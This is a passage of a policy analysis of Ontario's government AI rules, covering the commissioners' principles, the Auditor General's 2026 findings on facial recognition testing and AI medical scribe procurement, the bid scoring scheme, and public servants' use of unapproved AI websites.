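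The commissioner's distinction between principles and technical rules answers much of McCarthy's argument. Keeping testing methods and reporting forms out of a statute makes sense, because rules written in 2024 for chatbots might fit badly with today's AI agents, which can act across several systems. But a ban on social scoring and a right to complain to an independent body don't become outdated when the models improve.

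The government has also been slow to use the flexibility it asked for. The cyber security regulation took effect 17 months after the Act did, and after 22 months there still seems to be no regulation on AI.

The legislature did not adopt the main changes that the Law Commission and the privacy commissioner had proposed for Schedule 1. The Act has no purpose clause, public registry, independent oversight or whistleblower protection. In *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* (Urosevic, 2026), Christopher Parsons, the director of research and technology at the privacy commissioner's office, called the government's effort "highly laudable" but said the Act was "no more than an empty shell".

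### The two commissions' own principles

At the November 2024 hearing, Kosseim asked for the Act to require AI to be valid and reliable, safe, privacy-protective, transparent, accountable and "human rights-affirming". On January 21, 2026, her office (the IPC) and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) published *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out principles with almost the same names. It covers the broader public sector as well as ministries and agencies, so it offers guidance to hospitals and school boards that have no binding AI rules under the Directive or the Act.

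The two commissions had been asking for such rules since at least 2023, when they issued a joint statement urging the province to develop "effective guardrails" for public sector AI, according to Scassa's *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*. Kosseim told Global News in 2026 that the technology was "evolving very rapidly".

The principles are not binding. The commissions "strongly encourage" institutions to adopt them, but also plan to use them when assessing how organizations use AI. This gives the principles some practical weight, since the privacy commissioner can already issue orders under privacy law. A university would not break any law just by ignoring the principles, but it could have a harder time defending its AI system in an investigation.

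In a diplomatic letter to the Secretary of Cabinet, who heads the public service, the privacy commissioner and the Ontario Human Rights Commission present their principles and the Directive's as complementary and aim to avoid "adding burden to users". But on several points they ask for much more than the Directive requires.

On testing, the Directive requires an AI system to work as intended, while the commissions want it to meet independent testing standards. In their letter, they tell institutions to verify the system's performance in real conditions without relying on the vendor's word. For the heating benefit, the ministry would need evidence that the tool worked on the ministry's own applications, including those from different communities, and not just an accuracy figure from a sales brochure.

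The commissions also want people to be able to opt out of high-risk automated decisions that could materially affect their well-being, and have a human decide instead. For lower-risk automated decisions, they want people to have at least a right of review. The Directive offers neither right. It's less clear how these rights would apply to the heating tool, because a caseworker already makes the final decision. The principles don't define "high-risk" or specify how much a human has to do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

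The commissions ask for AI systems to be "traceable", which means an institution should keep thorough records of them. The records should cover the model, the data its developers used to train and test it, and how it has performed since, including its failures. Without them, the ministry might be unable to explain why its tool had flagged a particular tenant.

One of the Directive's principles is that public servants will have a way to raise concerns about AI. The commissions also want employees to be able to report violations to an independent oversight body without fear of reprisal. The new whistleblower protection in privacy law covers only violations of that law, so it might not help a caseworker who reported that the heating tool was unfair to large families.

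The cabinet could make some of this binding without new legislation. Section 7 of the Act lets the cabinet require records of a system's performance and set rules for human oversight, and the cabinet could probably require independent testing as a step in managing risk. The commissions also want an independent body that can enforce the principles and order corrections. The Act doesn't let the cabinet create one, so that would probably take a new statute.

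## What happened when Ontario bought and used AI under these rules?

The main evidence is a special report that Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, released on May 12, 2026. Her auditors examined two purchases, a facial recognition system and a set of medical note-taking tools, and found that officials had relied heavily on what the vendors told them. They also found that public servants who used generative AI mostly used websites that the government had not approved.

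The audit ran from January to November 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the government's internal AI guidance and examined procurement files and usage data. They also tested a selection of AI projects from five fiscal years against the Directive. They published detailed results for only one of those projects, the facial recognition system, so it is hard to know how typical its problems are.

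The Ministry agreed with all five recommendations addressed to it. Supply Ontario agreed with four of its five and with part of the other. Some of the Ministry's replies describe changes made after November 2025, which the auditors have not verified. The auditors plan to follow up in two years, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Ontario Auditor General Releases Four Special Reports* (2026).

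Nobody else seems to be checking in public before then. The legislature's public accounts committee can hold hearings on audits, and its agenda shows a closed-session briefing on May 25 that included the AI audit (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, *Committee Business*, 2026). That day the committee voted to review the three other audits released with it (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts*, 2026), and there is no sign of a later hearing on AI. The auditor's annual report followed on December 1. The highlights listed in one news article cover subways, animal welfare, government advertising and vaccination, but not AI (Freeman, *Ontario’s auditor general has released her latest report. Here are the highlights*, 2026).

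### A facial recognition system tested on 214 people

The Document Verification Service will let people prove their identity online before they use government services. It is the first AI system the OPS plans to offer directly to the public. The user records a live video while smiling or moving their face, and the software checks that the video shows a real person and that the face matches. The service may eventually cover social assistance and health programs, so a wrongful rejection could delay someone's benefits.

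The Ministry bought the system from Interac, the company behind Canada's debit card network, and had two test reports from the vendor. The first, from November 2022, covered 214 people, a group the report described as "too small". The group was also not diverse enough to represent Canada's population. The second, from February 2023, examined how well the system caught attempts to fool it, but only with people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

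A small sample is especially likely to miss problems that affect small groups. Suppose 5% of the 214 people, or about 11, belonged to one ethnic group. If the system wrongly rejected one in ten people from that group, there would still be a 31% chance that it accepted all 11 and the test missed the problem.

The product is also proprietary, and the auditors found that it did not reveal how it made decisions. If it rejects someone, officials may not be able to tell whether the cause was bad lighting, an old photo or bias. The Ministry had not challenged the gaps in the vendor's tests and had no plan for more representative testing or for monitoring bias after launch.

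The auditors called this non-compliance with the Directive, which they said requires training and testing on representative data. The published Directive has no such requirement. Its closest provisions are the principle of non-discrimination and a definition of validity, where the Government of Ontario warns about systems "poorly generalized to data and settings beyond their training". When the Ontario Human Rights Commission and the privacy commissioner compared their own principles with the Directive in January 2026, they treated representative data as a detail that their principles add.

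The requirement may come from the AI Playbook or the AI Workbook. The auditors reviewed both and attributed their list of requirements to the Ministry. The government does not appear to have published either document, so the source is unconfirmed. The Ministry did not dispute the requirement in its reply.

The Ministry agreed to check vendors' tests more thoroughly. It also said that it had since adopted a phased rollout with testing on diverse users, and that people could use other channels, such as going in person. The in-person option is probably the most useful, because people can turn to it if the software fails them. But the Ministry gave no test results. Its reply also discussed grounding AI systems in approved data sources, which makes sense for a chatbot but would do little for a system that has trouble with certain faces.

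The 2022 and 2023 tests may also soon be out of date, if they aren't already. In May 2026, Interac (2026) announced that it was adding technology from Incode, another company, to detect deepfakes and confirm that a user is live. Biometric Update's *Interac deepens identity verification push with Incode partnership* gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. If Ontario's version gets the upgrade, the Ministry will need new tests. It could also ask for results from the Canada Revenue Agency, which Interac says uses its document verification service to register people for online tax accounts.

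### Twenty approved note-taking tools

An AI scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the medical note. The Ministry of Health started a program to bring these tools to clinicians, and Supply Ontario ran the competition to choose vendors. It consulted Ontario Health, the agency that oversees the health system, and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools.

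Supply Ontario approved 20 companies as vendors of record, or suppliers qualified in advance. Health care providers can buy from them without running their own full competition. According to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the arrangement took effect on April 27, 2025 and runs for three years. Providers don't have to use it, so a clinic can still buy a tool that nobody in government has reviewed.

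As part of the competition, each bidder's software had to produce notes from the same two simulated consultations. Medical professionals then compared the notes with the recordings. All 20 of the products that Supply Ontario went on to approve had made mistakes:

- Nine fabricated information. Some notes included blood tests that nobody had mentioned, or stated that there were "no masses found" when the recording contained nothing about masses.
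- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations, and six did so in both.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often these tools make errors in an ordinary clinic, and the auditors did not compare the tools' notes with notes that doctors write themselves. The products have probably changed since early 2025. But the test was easy to game. Vendors generated the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

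Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had arisen only in testing. They did come from simulated consultations, and the auditors reported no harm to patients, but Supply Ontario had approved these products and clinicians had been able to buy them for a year. In CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, Crawford said the software was "not actually in operational use with doctors", but he also said that doctors using AI scribes were saving five to seven hours a week. Spence said her own doctor had used an AI scribe during a recent visit.

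He also argued that doctors make the final decisions, as CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* reported. OntarioMD tells doctors to review every note, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. Some errors are also harder to catch in review. A doctor may spot the wrong drug immediately, but nothing on the page shows that a remark about a patient's mood is missing. The auditors recommended a mandatory confirmation step. Supply Ontario agreed, but committed only to working out with vendors whether such a step is feasible in future purchases.

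### Missing security documents

Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had not submitted any of the outside security audits or certifications that Supply Ontario accepted. Five had not submitted threat risk assessments and privacy impact assessments. All 20 had declared that they kept the necessary documents. Supply Ontario also accepted vendors' word that they stored and processed data in Canada.

This is hard to reconcile with Supply Ontario's web page, which tells buyers that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". One possible explanation is that bidders could submit either the documents or a timeline for providing them, so a vendor could have met the requirement by promising to provide them later. A clinician reading the page would not know that. In June 2025, Supply Ontario's *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025) had told clinicians that the approved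 products met provincial requirements for data security and privacy.

Supply Ontario has now added a requirement for an annual outside security report to all current contracts. It also agreed to require bias test results in future purchases. In this purchase, vendors only had to describe how they controlled bias, such as bias against patients whose accents the software might misinterpret.

The danger of relying on vendors' claims became clearer in June 2026. Vescera (2026), in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, found that the website for ADGScribe, an approved product, carried testimonials from doctors who appeared not to exist.

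There is still a good case for an approved list. In September 2024, before the arrangement existed, an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Without a list, clinicians would have to judge each product's security themselves.

### How a bidder could pass with zero for accuracy

The competition had two stages. In the first, vendors attested that they met the mandatory requirements. In the second, evaluators scored each vendor out of 530 points, with 371 needed for approval.

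| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| System security, including risk assessments and outside audits | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Business matters, such as training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
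| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

No criterion had a minimum score. A bidder could get zero for accuracy, bias and security, losing 123 points, and still reach 407. There is no evidence that any approved vendor scored this low.

A bidder's location mattered far more than the quality of its notes. A bidder with useless notes lost only 20 points, but one with no points for its presence in Ontario needed a perfect score on everything else to reach the pass mark of 371.

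The auditors wanted Supply Ontario to give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy, and to set minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario refused to increase the weight, replying that it was appropriate once the mandatory first-stage criteria were counted too. That is reasonable as far as the total weight goes, because the four subjects already made up 243 of the 530 points (46%). But the first stage offered weak protection, because it could exclude only vendors who admitted that they fell short.

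Supply Ontario accepted the second proposal, though it described minimums mainly as a way to emphasize security and privacy. Minimum scores would probably help more than new weights. If a tool had to score at least 15 out of 20 for accuracy, for example, points for an Ontario head office could not make up for a lower score.

It also agreed to "consider" live demonstrations, which would make it harder for vendors to submit only their best results. Live demonstrations are clearly practical, since the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that a national program used them along with vendor testing. That program drew on Ontario's work and offered funded scribe licences to as many as 10,000 clinicians, according to the same report.

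Two Ontario doctors who use AI scribes, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, thought the reliance on vendors' claims was a bigger problem than the hallucinations. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, they called for independent verification before Supply Ontario buys its next major health system, a province-wide electronic medical record for primary care.

### Did the Directive apply to the scribes?

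Supply Ontario is a provincial agency, so it has to follow the Directive. But the Directive's duties for agencies apply when they use AI to develop or deliver their own programs, and Supply Ontario was choosing AI scribes for other people to use, mostly family doctors and other clinicians whom the Directive does not bind. On a narrow reading, the Directive did not require anyone to complete its risk management process for the scribes, and its disclosure rules do not require anyone to tell patients about them.

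The Directive can also be read more broadly, because its introduction calls for consistent rules at every stage of an AI system's life, including procurement. The Ministry of Health also started and partly funded the program, so the scribes are arguably part of how the government delivers it. On this reading, someone in government should have assessed their risks under the Directive.

The auditors did not settle this question. They called the gaps in the facial recognition tests non-compliance, but for the scribes they only recommended that Supply Ontario follow the Directive's principles in future AI purchases. The answer would be clearer if a ministry bought a scribe from the list for its own nurses, because the ministry would then be using AI in its own program.

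### What public servants used

Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 OPS staff visited roughly 400 AI websites on government devices. Microsoft Defender, a security tool, scored 244 of the sites at five or less out of ten, which the auditors treated as unsafe or unsecured. Of those sites, 15% were unrelated to work and had inappropriate content.

These figures count websites, not visits, so they don't mean that 60% of AI use was unsafe. The auditors did not report a leak of personal information, but the Ministry would have had difficulty detecting one. It could see which sites staff visited and how much data they sent, but not whether they had uploaded someone's health card.

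The Ministry had offered a course on responsible AI use since January 2024. The auditors considered it comprehensive, but it was optional, and by August 2025 only 1,800 of 55,000 staff, or 3%, had completed it. The Ministry replied that it had since blocked high-risk AI websites and was working out how to make sure all staff take the training.

Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website approved for staff, and it accounted for 6% of their use of such sites from April 22 to August 18, 2025. Crawford disputed this. "Co-Pilot is the product the public servants use," he told reporters. Global News had reported in November 2025, citing internal government presentations, that more than 15,000 civil servants used Copilot every week.

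Both numbers can be right, because one measures a share of usage and the other counts people. If 15,000 people each opened Copilot once a week and 12,000 people each used other sites 20 times a week, Copilot's share would be about 6%. The numbers also come from different dates, and Copilot use may have grown after August. By the audit's release, the Ministry was reporting about 23,000 users a month. Copilot's share of usage could now be much higher, but the government has not published a newer figure. The numbers don't support the claim that staff used only Copilot, at least in mid-2025.

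Even Copilot did not always protect the data staff entered. Staff who opened it in Microsoft Edge were signed in automatically, which turned on the protections. In Chrome or Firefox, they could use it without signing in, and so without the protections. The auditors recommended blocking Copilot in browsers other than Edge, and the Ministry said it was evaluating its options.

Global News also reported that the government banned staff from using other chatbots in most cases. So for much of 2025, it prohibited using these tools for work but often did not block their websites, and it did not require the training that explained the risks.

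### A strategy with no banned uses

The OPS adopted its AI strategy, *Industrialize Artificial Intelligence Across Ontario*, in November 2024. Its four priorities were better services, a workforce with more AI skills, shared technology and government-wide governance. As of September 2025, the only other dedicated public strategies for government AI that the auditors found in Canada were Quebec's and the federal government's.

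Ontario's strategy set goals and assigned responsibilities, but it had no detailed initiatives, deadlines or measures of success. It did not identify where in government AI would be most useful or commit a budget, and it did not cover environmental effects, which every other jurisdiction in the comparison addressed. The federal strategy listed actions for each priority that departments could start or finish within two years.

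Cam Vidler, who co-founded an AI company and was once chief of staff to Ontario's finance minister, does not think a government needs a comprehensive plan. He told Global News that officials should pick a few error-prone processes and automate those. They would still have to choose where to begin, and the auditors found that the Ministry had no structured list of upcoming projects and had not studied which projects had worked elsewhere.

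The lack of bans is a more serious gap. The Ministry had not ruled out any use of AI, although the Act allows regulations that do so. The auditors pointed to the European Union, which bans social scoring by governments and AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of children or people with disabilities. A ban in a strategy document would not have much force by itself, but officials would know from it which projects not to propose. Without one, a ministry that wanted to score people on their behaviour would have to put the idea through the Directive's risk process. Reviewers might well reject it, but no AI rule would require them to.

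The Ministry agreed to improve the strategy, with clear priorities, action items and a timeline for regular reviews, but did not commit to banning anything.
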